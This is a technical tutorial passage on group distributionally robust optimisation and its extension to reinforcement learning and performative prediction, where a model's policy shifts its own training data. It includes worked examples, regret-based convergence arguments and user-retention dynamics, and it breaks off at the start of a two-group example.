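# Distributionally robust optimisation when the training data depends on the learner's own policy

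## Group DRO and adaptive reweighting on fixed data

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) aims to improve a machine-learning model's performance on the part of its data where it does worst. A developer divides the data into groups, such as patient populations, languages, kinds of task or simulated environments. Training then gives more weight to the groups on which the model currently does badly. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists uses in recommendation systems, in healthcare, where a model may work less well for some patients than others, and in language processing, where the topics of the text may shift.

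Group DRO comes from supervised learning, where a model trains on a data set collected once. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its own actions, so its behaviour determines what data it sees next. Much the same is true of a deployed service whose users react to it. Group DRO's guarantees depend on fixed data at several points, and examining the fixed case shows where.

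### Averages that hide a failing group

Most training adjusts a model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over all training examples. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example.

Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 X-rays, 950 from a large clinic and 50 from a small one, and a model correctly classifies 99% of the large clinic's images but only 40% of the small clinic's. Its average accuracy is 96%. Optimising this average puts little weight on the small clinic, because an improvement of half a percentage point at the large clinic raises the average as much as an improvement of nine and a half points at the small one.

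A neural network can be accurate on average and still do badly on a rare group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. In training, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a network could get most answers right from the background. Ordinary training gave 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with hair colour as the label and blond men as the rarest group, it gave 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

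One simple approach is to give small groups a larger, fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by sampling every group equally often. It worked fairly well on the two image datasets, with 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds against 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%) and well below group DRO (77.7%). A group's size is a poor guide to its difficulty, so group DRO sets the weights by how well the model is doing on each group.

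### The objective

Let there be $m$ groups, and let $P_g$ be the distribution of data in group $g$. The expected loss on that group is $L_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; z)]$, where $z$ is one example. The group weights $q = (q_1, \dots, q_m)$ are non-negative numbers that sum to one. Group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_q \; \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta).$$

For a given θ, the inner maximum is the model's loss on its worst mixture of groups. The outer minimisation finds the θ that makes this loss smallest. The ambiguity set, which is the set of data distributions the method guards against, consists of all mixtures of $P_1, \dots, P_m$. Training this way therefore protects the model against any change in the group proportions, but not against changes within a group.

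For fixed θ, putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss gives a worst-case mixture, because $\sum_g q_g L_g$ is a weighted average of the $m$ group losses and cannot exceed the largest. With losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4, the mixture (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) gives 0.96, while putting all the weight on the third group gives 1.4. If two groups tie for worst, any mixture of those two is equally bad. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) expresses the same fact in terms of linear programming, where the objective is linear in the weights and so has an optimum at a corner of the set of allowed weights. The problem is therefore equivalent to $\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$.

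Sagawa and colleagues show that if the loss is convex in θ (the loss at an average of two parameter settings is never above the average of their losses) and the parameter set meets some conditions, there are fixed weights for which the robust model also minimises the weighted loss. In principle, one could find these weights once and then train on them in the ordinary way, but finding them takes as much work as solving the robust problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points and a single parameter, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while the model that minimises the weighted loss has a worst-case loss of 1.0 for any fixed weights.

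### The algorithm, with two updates worked out

Sagawa and colleagues adjust θ and $q$ together. The weights start out equal, and each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly at random, then draw one example $z$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; z))$, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Move the parameters by a gradient step on the same example, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; z)$.

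Here $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. (The formal analysis multiplies the sampled loss and gradient by $m$, because each group turns up only once in $m$ steps on average. The step sizes can absorb that factor.)

Take three groups A, B and C with weights of 1/3 each, and let $\eta_q = 0.5$. Suppose the first example drawn comes from C and has a loss of 2.0. C's weight becomes $0.333 \times e^{1.0} = 0.906$, the three weights sum to 1.573, and rescaling gives 0.212 for A, 0.212 for B and 0.576 for C. The gradient step on C's example is then multiplied by 0.576. With $\eta_\theta = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 1, the parameters move by 0.058.

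Suppose the second draw comes from A, with a loss of 0.4. A's weight becomes $0.212 \times e^{0.2} = 0.259$. After rescaling, the weights are 0.247 for A, 0.202 for B and 0.550 for C. A gradient of the same length then moves the parameters by only 0.025.

B's weight fell in both updates although the algorithm never sampled it, and A's rose in the second although its loss was small. Both changes are sampling noise. Losses are non-negative, so whichever group is drawn gains weight relative to the rest, and the differences in loss determine the weights only over many draws. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this noise affects the number of examples needed. With one uniformly drawn group per step, guaranteeing an error of ε takes on the order of $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ examples. Drawing one example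 from every group at every step, and updating all the weights at once, reduces this to the order of $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$. Drawing groups in proportion to $q$ and updating the weights with a bandit algorithm (one that chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the outcome of the option chosen) achieves the same order with a single example per step.

Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021), in *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, note that this exponential update is a mirror-descent step with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its measure of distance. The KL divergence from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_g q_g \log(q_g / p_g)$, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they separate. The new weights maximise $\eta_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{old}})$, so the update trades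 a higher weighted loss against the size of the change. No weight reaches exactly zero. If the weights start uniform and every group's loss is observed at each step, the weight of group $g$ is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q \sum_s L_g(\theta_s))$, where $s$ runs over all past steps. The weights therefore still depend on the losses of earlier versions of the model.

In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO with ordinary settings gave the same worst-group test accuracy on CelebA as ordinary training, 41.1%. The networks fitted almost every training example in every group, so the group weights had very little training loss to act on. Group DRO helped once a strong penalty on large parameters stopped the networks from fitting everything. Its worst-group accuracy then reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds, against 37.8% and 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

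### Softmax weights

Putting all the weight on the worst group correctly solves the inner problem but can hinder training. Michel and colleagues point out that if one task is much harder than the rest, training can get stuck on it and give no weight to others that could still improve. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, add that the worst task keeps changing, which makes the objective unstable, and that performance estimates are unreliable for rarely sampled tasks. A common remedy is to penalise $q$ for deviating from the uniform distribution. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) includes such a penalty to keep the weights from collapsing onto one group.

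The inner problem becomes

$$\max_q \; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) - \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_g q_g \log(m q_g),$$

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the uniform weights $1/m$, and η > 0 says how cheap it is to leave them. Add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the weights sum to one, differentiate with respect to $q_g$ and set the result to zero:

$$L_g(\theta) - \frac{1}{\eta}\big(\log(m q_g) + 1\big) + \lambda = 0.$$

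Solving for $q_g$ gives $\exp(\eta L_g(\theta))$ times a factor that is the same for every group. Since the weights must sum to one, that factor can only be the normaliser:

$$q_g^* = \frac{\exp(\eta L_g(\theta))}{\sum_{j=1}^m \exp(\eta L_j(\theta))}.$$

This is the softmax of the group losses. For losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 and η = 1, the weights are 0.18, 0.22 and 0.60. With η = 5, the worst group's weight rises to 0.99, and as η approaches zero, all three weights approach one third. Corrado and colleagues derive the same formula using a hard limit on the divergence instead of a penalty, and the limit then determines η.

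Substituting the softmax back into the penalised problem gives $\frac{1}{\eta} \log\big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_g \exp(\eta L_g(\theta))\big)$, a smooth approximation to the worst-group loss. It never exceeds the worst-group loss and is at most $(\log m)/\eta$ below it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (2022) uses this approximation, in a version that differs by a constant, to replace group DRO's objective with a smoother one, with a known bound on the error.

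The softmax formula resembles the algorithm's exponential update, but it uses only the current losses, whereas the update accumulates all past ones. Corrado and colleagues combine the two by taking exponential steps of size α on the penalised problem. Their new weights are proportional to $q_{\text{old}}^{\,1-\alpha/\eta}\,(q^*)^{\alpha/\eta}$, a geometric blend of the old weights and the current softmax. The ratio α/η sets how quickly the influence of old losses decays.

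### Why the two updates approach the best worst case

The standard proof treats training as a repeated game. In round $t$ a learner picks θ_t and an adversary picks $q_t$. The learner wants $\sum_g q_{t,g} L_g(\theta_t)$ to be small, and the adversary wants it to be large. Write this sum as $q_t \cdot L(\theta_t)$. A player's online regret is how much worse its sequence of choices did than the best single choice in hindsight. If the regrets over $T$ rounds are at most $R_q$ for the adversary and $R_\theta$ for the learner, then

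$$\max_q \sum_t q \cdot L(\theta_t) \;\le\; \sum_t q_t \cdot L(\theta_t) + R_q,$$

$$\sum_t q_t \cdot L(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_\theta \sum_t q_t \cdot L(\theta) + R_\theta.$$

Chain the two together and divide by $T$. On the left, the best fixed $q$ is again a single group. On the right, $q_t \cdot L(\theta)$ is a weighted average of group losses and so is at most $\max_g L_g(\theta)$, whatever $q_t$ was. Hence

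$$\max_g \frac{1}{T} \sum_t L_g(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) + \frac{R_q + R_\theta}{T}.$$

The first term on the right is the minimax value, the lowest worst-group loss that any model can achieve. If both regrets grow only like $\sqrt{T}$, the remaining term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the averaged play approaches that value.

The adversary can easily achieve low regret. When losses lie between 0 and $B$ and the adversary observes every group's loss, the exponential update with a suitable step size has regret of at most $B\sqrt{2T \log m}$ over $T$ rounds with $m$ groups. With four groups, $B = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, that is under 0.017 per round. The bound holds for any sequence of losses, including one that an opponent chooses in response to the weights.

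So far, the argument needs convexity only to justify the assumption that the learner has low regret. Gradient descent guarantees low regret when the losses are convex in θ, but not in general. Convexity also matters if we want a single final model, because the inequality only bounds each group's loss averaged over all the models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$. If training alternates between a model with group losses of 0 and 1 and a model with group losses of 1 and 0, both groups have an average loss of 0.5, but each model has a worst-group loss of 1. When the losses are convex, the averaged parameters $\bar\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \theta_t$ avoid this problem, because $L_g(\bar\theta)$ is at most the average of the $L_g(\theta_t)$. Zhang and colleagues return this averaged model, and Sagawa and colleagues prove their convergence rate for it. Corrado and colleagues bound only the average over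 iterates and assume that the learner has low regret.

The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues assumes that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, so it does not cover their own experiments, which use neural networks. They report that the algorithm still behaved well. This gap between theory and experiment matters more in reinforcement learning, because the argument can fail for any single policy.

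### Reinforcement learning terms and GRPO

A policy is a rule for acting: $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a learner with parameters θ takes action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one run of a task from its start to its end, and the return is the total reward that the policy collects on the way. Later rewards may count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The expected return on task $i$ is

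$$J_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where τ is the sequence of states and actions in an episode and $r_i$ is the task's reward. In the supervised loss $L_g(\theta)$, the parameters appear only inside the loss. Here they also appear under the expectation sign, because the policy generates the episodes.

The robust objective carries over with a change of sign, because higher returns are better. Corrado and colleagues give each task a target return $J_i^{\text{ref}}$ and define the return gap as the shortfall from that target, $\max\{J_i^{\text{ref}} - J_i(\theta),\, 0\}$. The gap replaces the loss, so the adversary puts weight on the tasks furthest below their targets.

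Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by sampling actions from it and making the ones that turned out well more likely. Each sampled action gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than some baseline. The update follows the average of the advantage times the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response (or, at a finer level, each successive token). The reward is often 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a prompt.

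Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that many developers use to train language models on reasoning tasks. Its distinctive feature is the baseline. Other methods train a second network to predict the expected reward; GRPO draws several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. As Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, write it, rollout $j$ out of $n$ has the advantage

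$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ rewards for that prompt, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one of four rollouts is correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the wrong ones about −0.58. GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to a narrow band around one, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can push the policy. The "group" in its name is the set of rollouts for one prompt and has nothing to do with the groups of group DRO, which in this setting are sets of prompts or tasks.

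### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

The game argument needs each group's distribution to stay fixed. The adversary's regret bound would still hold if the data changed, since it holds for any sequence of losses. But the minimax value on the right-hand side, $\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$, is a fixed target only if $L_g$ is the same function in every round. Some methods allow for uncertainty about the group distributions. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) replaces each training point with a nearby point that is worse for the current model, then updates the group weights by the usual mirror step. But the original training set does not change in response to the model.

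Adaptive reweighting also assumes that the measured loss tracks performance, since it updates the weights using only the sampled loss. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicit and observe that the GRPO objective violates it. When all rollouts for a prompt have the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a task the policy always fails can have the same loss as one it has mastered.

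Data from every group must remain available. The algorithm's first step can sample from any group without limit, and the convergence rates depend on this. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption common but warn that it may not hold in practice, because data can cost far more to collect for some groups than for others. They give separate rates for when each group has its own sample budget, and a group with a small budget converges more slowly. These budgets are still fixed in advance, so they do not shrink when the model performs badly.

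Finally, group membership must not change during training. In Waterbirds, a picture of a waterbird on land stays in its group however the network classifies it, so a high weight on that group always applies to the same 56 images. Panaganti and colleagues instead group prompts by the policy's recent success rate, so prompts move between groups as the policy improves.

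## How a policy changes its own training data

If a model's behaviour affects its data, each group's distribution is a function of the model's parameters. The loss of group $g$ becomes

$$L_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_g(\theta)}[\ell(x;\theta)],$$

where $x$ is one example and $D_g(\theta)$ is the distribution of the group's data while a model with parameters θ is in use. Group DRO on fixed data is the special case in which $D_g(\theta)$ is the same distribution $P_g$ for every θ. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call $D$ the distribution map, and call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about.

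### Four ways the data can change

The data within a group can change because the policy's actions lead to new situations. A robot that learns to open doors starts collecting data about rooms it had never entered, although the building hasn't changed. This happens routinely in reinforcement learning because a new policy visits different states and takes different actions, which changes the occupancy measure (the expected frequency of each state-action pair). For this reason, Perdomo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction.

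Group sizes can change too. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it, and their share of the incoming data falls. If only the sizes change, every $L_g$ stays the same, and the ambiguity set already contains every mixture of the groups. The immediate harm is to estimation, because fewer examples come from the group that most needs them.

Examples can also move between groups. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help where the chance is low. Suppose a district's high-risk group is everyone below 50%, and it contains one student at 10% and one at 40%. If tutoring lifts the second student to 60%, that student leaves the group, and the group's average falls from 25% to 10%, although nobody's prospects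 got worse.

Finally, the policy can change how the outside world responds to its actions. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of autonomous vehicles, which affect how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The same manoeuvre at the same junction may therefore have a different result a year later. In the robot's case, the effects of each action in the building stay the same.

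These channels overlap. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) mentions bank customers who open more credit lines because the bank judges them with a model that uses the number of open lines. Their reaction to the model also changes the data within their group.

Izzo and colleagues call a shift endogenous when the choice of model causes it, and exogenous when it would happen whatever the learner did. For example, the shift is exogenous when a medical imaging model is moved to a hospital with different scanners, or when the climate changes after a weather model is trained.

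It can be hard to tell from the data alone whether the deployed model or something else caused a drift. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. If the data drift while the deployed model stays the same, their map from models to distributions cannot explain the drift. Either the cause lies elsewhere, or people are still reacting to an earlier change. Data that change just after a deployment might also have changed anyway. A developer could give two models to randomly chosen halves of the users and compare the resulting data, but this works only if the halves do not affect each other. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the detection problem for data streams.

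### The two terms of the gradient

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability density of $D_g(\theta)$, and assume that it changes smoothly with θ. Because θ now affects both the loss and the density, differentiating the group loss takes the product rule:

$$\nabla L_g(\theta) = \int \nabla \ell(x;\theta)\, p_\theta(x)\, dx + \int \ell(x;\theta)\, \nabla p_\theta(x)\, dx.$$

Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, both integrals are expectations over the group's current data:

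$$\nabla L_g(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell(x;\theta)]}_{\text{loss term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x;\theta)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x)]}_{\text{data term}}.$$

Descending along the loss term reduces loss on the current distribution of examples. The data term accounts for how a change in θ would alter that distribution, and descending along it makes high-loss examples rarer. If a shift is exogenous, $p_\theta$ does not depend on θ and the data term is zero.

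Supervised group DRO follows only the loss term, because its step uses $\nabla \ell$ on a sampled example. Reweighting the groups does not add the missing data term, because the weight $q_g$ only multiplies the gradient that the algorithm computes. A higher weight on the worst group therefore just produces a larger step along the loss term.

To include the data term, a learner needs $\nabla \log p_\theta$, which it usually does not know. Izzo and colleagues assume that the data come from a known family of distributions, such as a mixture of Gaussians, whose parameters $f(\theta)$ depend on the model in an unknown way. Their algorithm estimates $f$ after each deployment and compares past deployments to find how $f$ changes with $\theta$. It requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. This is feasible for a model with a few parameters, but a network with a million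 weights would need at least a million deployments unless something else is known about $f$.

### What a policy gradient leaves out

In reinforcement learning, the example $x$ is a whole episode τ and the loss is minus the return. The probability of an episode is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where ρ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the probability of each next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that ρ, $P$ and the reward function do not depend on the policy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's own factors have a gradient:

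$$\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The return of a given episode does not depend on θ either, so the loss term is zero and the policy gradient is just the data term. The gradient therefore accounts for the effects of the agent's actions, including any response from the environment before the episode ends. For example, if a pedestrian steps back as a car approaches, that response is part of $P$.

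Suppose that over several months pedestrians learn that these cars always stop, and begin to cross without looking. $P$ then depends on the policy, so the true gradient of $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ gains the terms $\nabla \log P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which the formula above leaves out. If dissatisfied users leave, the starting distribution also depends on the policy, and $\nabla \log \rho_\theta(s_0)$ is missing too. Each new batch of episodes contains the changed behaviour, so the policy can adapt to it afterwards. But the policy gradient does not account for the fact that the policy caused the change, or that a different policy would have avoided it.

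How much a policy gradient captures therefore depends on when an episode ends. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as a reinforcement learning problem. In principle, an episode could be long enough to include the pedestrians' learning, but it would then last months, and the developer would collect very few episodes.

Chen and Huang instead estimate the full gradient by trying slightly different policies and comparing the values they achieve. They prove that this method reaches, in polynomial time, the policy that performs best once its effect on the environment is counted. The proof requires a penalty that keeps the policy random, and the penalty must be strong enough relative to the environment's response. The proof also assumes that each state gets a minimum share of visits, and it covers policies that list a probability for every action in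 every state. In a real deployment, every comparison would have to wait for people to react to the policies being tried.

The distribution map is harder to apply when the environment reacts slowly. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the basic framework assumes that the environment has no memory and responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In one example, a political party adjusts its position while voters' opinions gradually change in response. Each poll samples opinions that are still changing, but the party cares about where they will settle. The paper's algorithm combines a term that adapts to the latest sample with one that anticipates the shift, so it requires the sensitivity of the settled distribution to the decision, either known in advance or learned.

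### Stable and optimal models

When the data depend on the model, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if it is best for the data it brings about, with those data held fixed. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once its effect on the data counts too. Perdomo and colleagues define both for a single distribution. The versions for the worst group are

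$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_g(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(x;\theta)],$$

$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_g(\theta)}[\ell(x;\theta)].$$

A model is stable if retraining would leave it unchanged. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check stability using only the data the model itself brings about, but checking optimality means comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data it would bring about.

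Neither performative stability nor performative optimality implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. Let the chance be $\frac12 + 0.2x + 0.1\theta x$, where the feature $x$ is 1 or −1, and let the model predict $\frac12 + \theta x$. With squared loss, the stable model has θ = 0.222 and the optimal one has θ = 0.25. The optimal θ is larger because predictions further from $\frac12$ also move the chance of heads further from $\frac12$, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This is a reason to be careful with performative optimality as a goal, since a loss that only measures predictive accuracy rewards a model for making people more predictable, whether or not this is good for them.

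Retraining does not always reach a stable model, and one may not exist. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to mixtures of models.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss curves upwards enough and the data respond weakly enough. Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex, its gradient changes at a rate of at most β in both the parameters and the data, and moving θ by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε in earth mover's distance. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a unique stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If the loss also changes at a rate of at most $L$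 in the data, the stable and optimal points are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart. The two points are therefore close when the data respond weakly, but they can be far apart otherwise.

### A worked example with two groups

Take a model with one parameter and the loss $\ell(x;\theta) = \theta^2/2 - \theta x$. Let group A's data have mean $1 + \theta/4$ and group B's data have mean $2 + \theta/4$. (Only the means matter, because the loss is linear in $x$.) Substituting them gives

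$$L_A(\theta) = \frac{\theta^2}{4} - \theta, \qquad L_B(\theta) = \frac{\theta^2}{4} - 2\theta.$$

For any positive θ, A's loss is higher than B's by θ, so A is the worst group. For negative θ, both losses are positive, which is worse than doing nothing (θ = 0), so the search only needs to cover positive θ.

Now retrain repeatedly for the worst group. If the current model is $\theta_t$, group A's data have mean $1 + \theta_t/4$, and the best model for those data is

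$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \frac{\theta_t}{4}.$$

Starting from zero, this gives 1, 1.25, 1.3125, 1.328 and so on, converging to θ = 4/3, where the worst-group loss is −0.889. Minimising $L_A$ directly gives θ = 2 and a worst-group loss of −1. Retraining on the data that results from deploying θ = 2 would give θ = 1.5, and further rounds would converge to 4/3.

Group A's gradient has two terms. The loss term is $\theta - (1 + \theta/4) = 3\theta/4 - 1$. The data term, which retraining misses, is $-\theta/4$, because raising $\theta$ by one unit raises the mean by ¼, and each unit increase in the mean lowers the loss by $\theta$.

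| θ | Loss term | Data term | Full gradient | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.750 |
| 4/3 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.889 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.000 |

At θ = 4/3 the loss term is zero, so a learner that follows only this term stops there, even though increasing θ would still reduce the worst-group loss.

The example satisfies the convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues, with β = γ = 1 and ε = ¼, so retraining converges. The group weights also correctly identify A as the worst group throughout. But the method solves a different problem from the one the developer cares about.

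Worst-group retraining can do worse for the worst group than ordinary retraining. If the two groups are equally large and the developer minimises the average loss, the update becomes $\theta_{t+1} = 1.5 + \theta_t/4$, which settles at θ = 2. This is the robust optimum, but only by coincidence. If group B's mean were $5 + \theta/4$, average retraining would settle at θ = 4, where A's loss is 0. Still, on fixed data, minimising the worst-group loss can never leave the worst group with a higher loss than minimising the average loss does, and here it can.

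If the data respond more strongly to the model, there may be no optimum. Suppose group A's mean is $1 + 3\theta/4$ and group B's is $2 + 3\theta/4$. Retraining still converges, now to θ = 4. But A's loss is $-\theta^2/4 - \theta$, which keeps falling as θ grows, so any θ above 4 gives a lower loss than the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that the loss can be concave once it includes the data's response, even when the ordinary loss is strongly convex and retraining converges. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) identifies extra conditions on the loss and the shift that restore convexity. Without them, gradient descent on the full objective cannot rely on convexity in the learner's parameters, which group DRO's guarantee required.

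Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested repeated robust retraining on simulated data. Their ambiguity set contains all distributions within a given divergence of the current data, so the method needs no group labels. They prove that retraining converges to a robustly stable point under conditions like those of Perdomo and colleagues, but they require the robust objective to be smooth. A hard maximum over groups has a kink wherever two groups tie for worst, so it can violate the smoothness condition.

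In one experiment, 80% of the examples came from a majority group and 20% from a minority, and individuals altered their features in response to a linear classifier. At the strongest response with reported accuracies, ordinary retraining reached 89.8% accuracy on the majority and 54.0% on the minority after 30 rounds. Robust retraining reached 73.8% and 66.0%, but its overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary retraining. Robust retraining can therefore still help a minority when the data respond to the model. However, the experiment compared only these two kinds of retraining and does not show how far either was from its performative optimum.

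Work on performative reinforcement learning has also focused mostly on stability. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets the policy affect both the rewards and the transition probabilities, and shows that repeatedly optimising a regularised objective converges to a stable policy under assumptions on how the environment responds. Chen and Huang developed their method because a stable policy can remain a fixed distance from the optimal one.

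### Policies trained on data that stay fixed

A policy can be trained on data that does not depend on it. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of human judgements. Each record contains a prompt, a preferred response, a rejected response and the group of the person who judged them. The method, abbreviated GRPO but unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, builds on direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, relative to a reference model, without training a separate reward model.

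The algorithm raises the weights of groups with high accumulated loss, much like that of Sagawa and colleagues. It samples groups in proportion to their size, then corrects for this so that small groups are not disadvantaged. The model generates none of the training responses, so each $D_g$ stays fixed and the data term is zero. If training adjusts only the last layer, the loss is also convex in the parameters, and the game between the learner and the group weights has an equilibrium. On opinion data from groups around the world, the method improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced the imbalance in losses. If the developer then asked people to compare the new model's responses, the next data set would depend on the policy again.

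In *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Mandal (2026) uses records of past decisions and outcomes to learn policies for deciding who should receive a treatment, such as job training. Since each person either received the treatment or did not, the method must estimate the outcome they would have had under the other decision. It combines a model of outcomes with a model of who received treatment, and its error depends on the product of the two models' errors. The version that accounts for changes in group proportions maximises the policy's benefit under the worst allowed change. Its error bound depends heavily on groups with few records, and Mandal recommends collecting more data from them.

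Mandal assumes that the distribution within each group stays fixed and only the proportions change. His experiment tests the version without groups, using simulated data modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme. He trains the policy on three counties and tests it on three others, where the effect of education on the benefit of treatment has the opposite sign. One robust variant, which optimises for the worst-off part of the population, did markedly better than the standard method in some of the new counties. But the shift between counties is exogenous, because the new counties would have differed whatever policy he trained. If people instead changed their schooling to qualify for the programme, the policy would alter the data within each group, and the group version's error bound would no longer apply.

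## Groups that shrink when a model serves them badly

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a model with repeated rounds to study how users leave a service that works badly for them. In each round the developer trains a model on the current users' data and deploys it, some users leave, and new ones arrive. The expected number of users in group $g$ in the next round is

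$$N_g^{t+1} = N_g^t \, \nu(L_g(\theta_t)) + b_g.$$

Here $b_g$ is the number of arrivals, and the retention function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises. A group's share $\alpha_g$ is its number of users divided by the total.

Small differences in retention compound into large differences in group size. If a group gains $b_g$ users per round and keeps a constant fraction $\nu$ of its existing users, it settles at $b_g/(1-\nu)$ users. With ten arrivals per round, that is 100 users at 90% retention and 50 users at 80%.

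Here the policy changes only the sizes of the groups. As users leave, the model with the lowest worst-group loss therefore stays the same, but the model with the lowest average loss changes because the average weights each group by its share of users.

Hashimoto and colleagues use the term representation disparity for a low average loss that hides a high loss on a small group, and disparity amplification for the growth of that disparity as users leave. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the disparity arises before anyone has left. If the groups differ in size and variance, the model trained on everyone can be very close to one that ignores the minority's distinctive features. Training can spend a long time learning only the majority's traits, and the paper gives a lower bound on the extra training needed to get past this stage.

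### Two groups with different targets

Suppose a model outputs a single number θ. The target is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, so under squared loss A's loss is $\theta^2$ and B's is $(1-\theta)^2$. In each round, the fraction of a group's users who stay is 1 minus the group's loss, and ten new users join each group. The service starts with 60 users in A and 40 in B.

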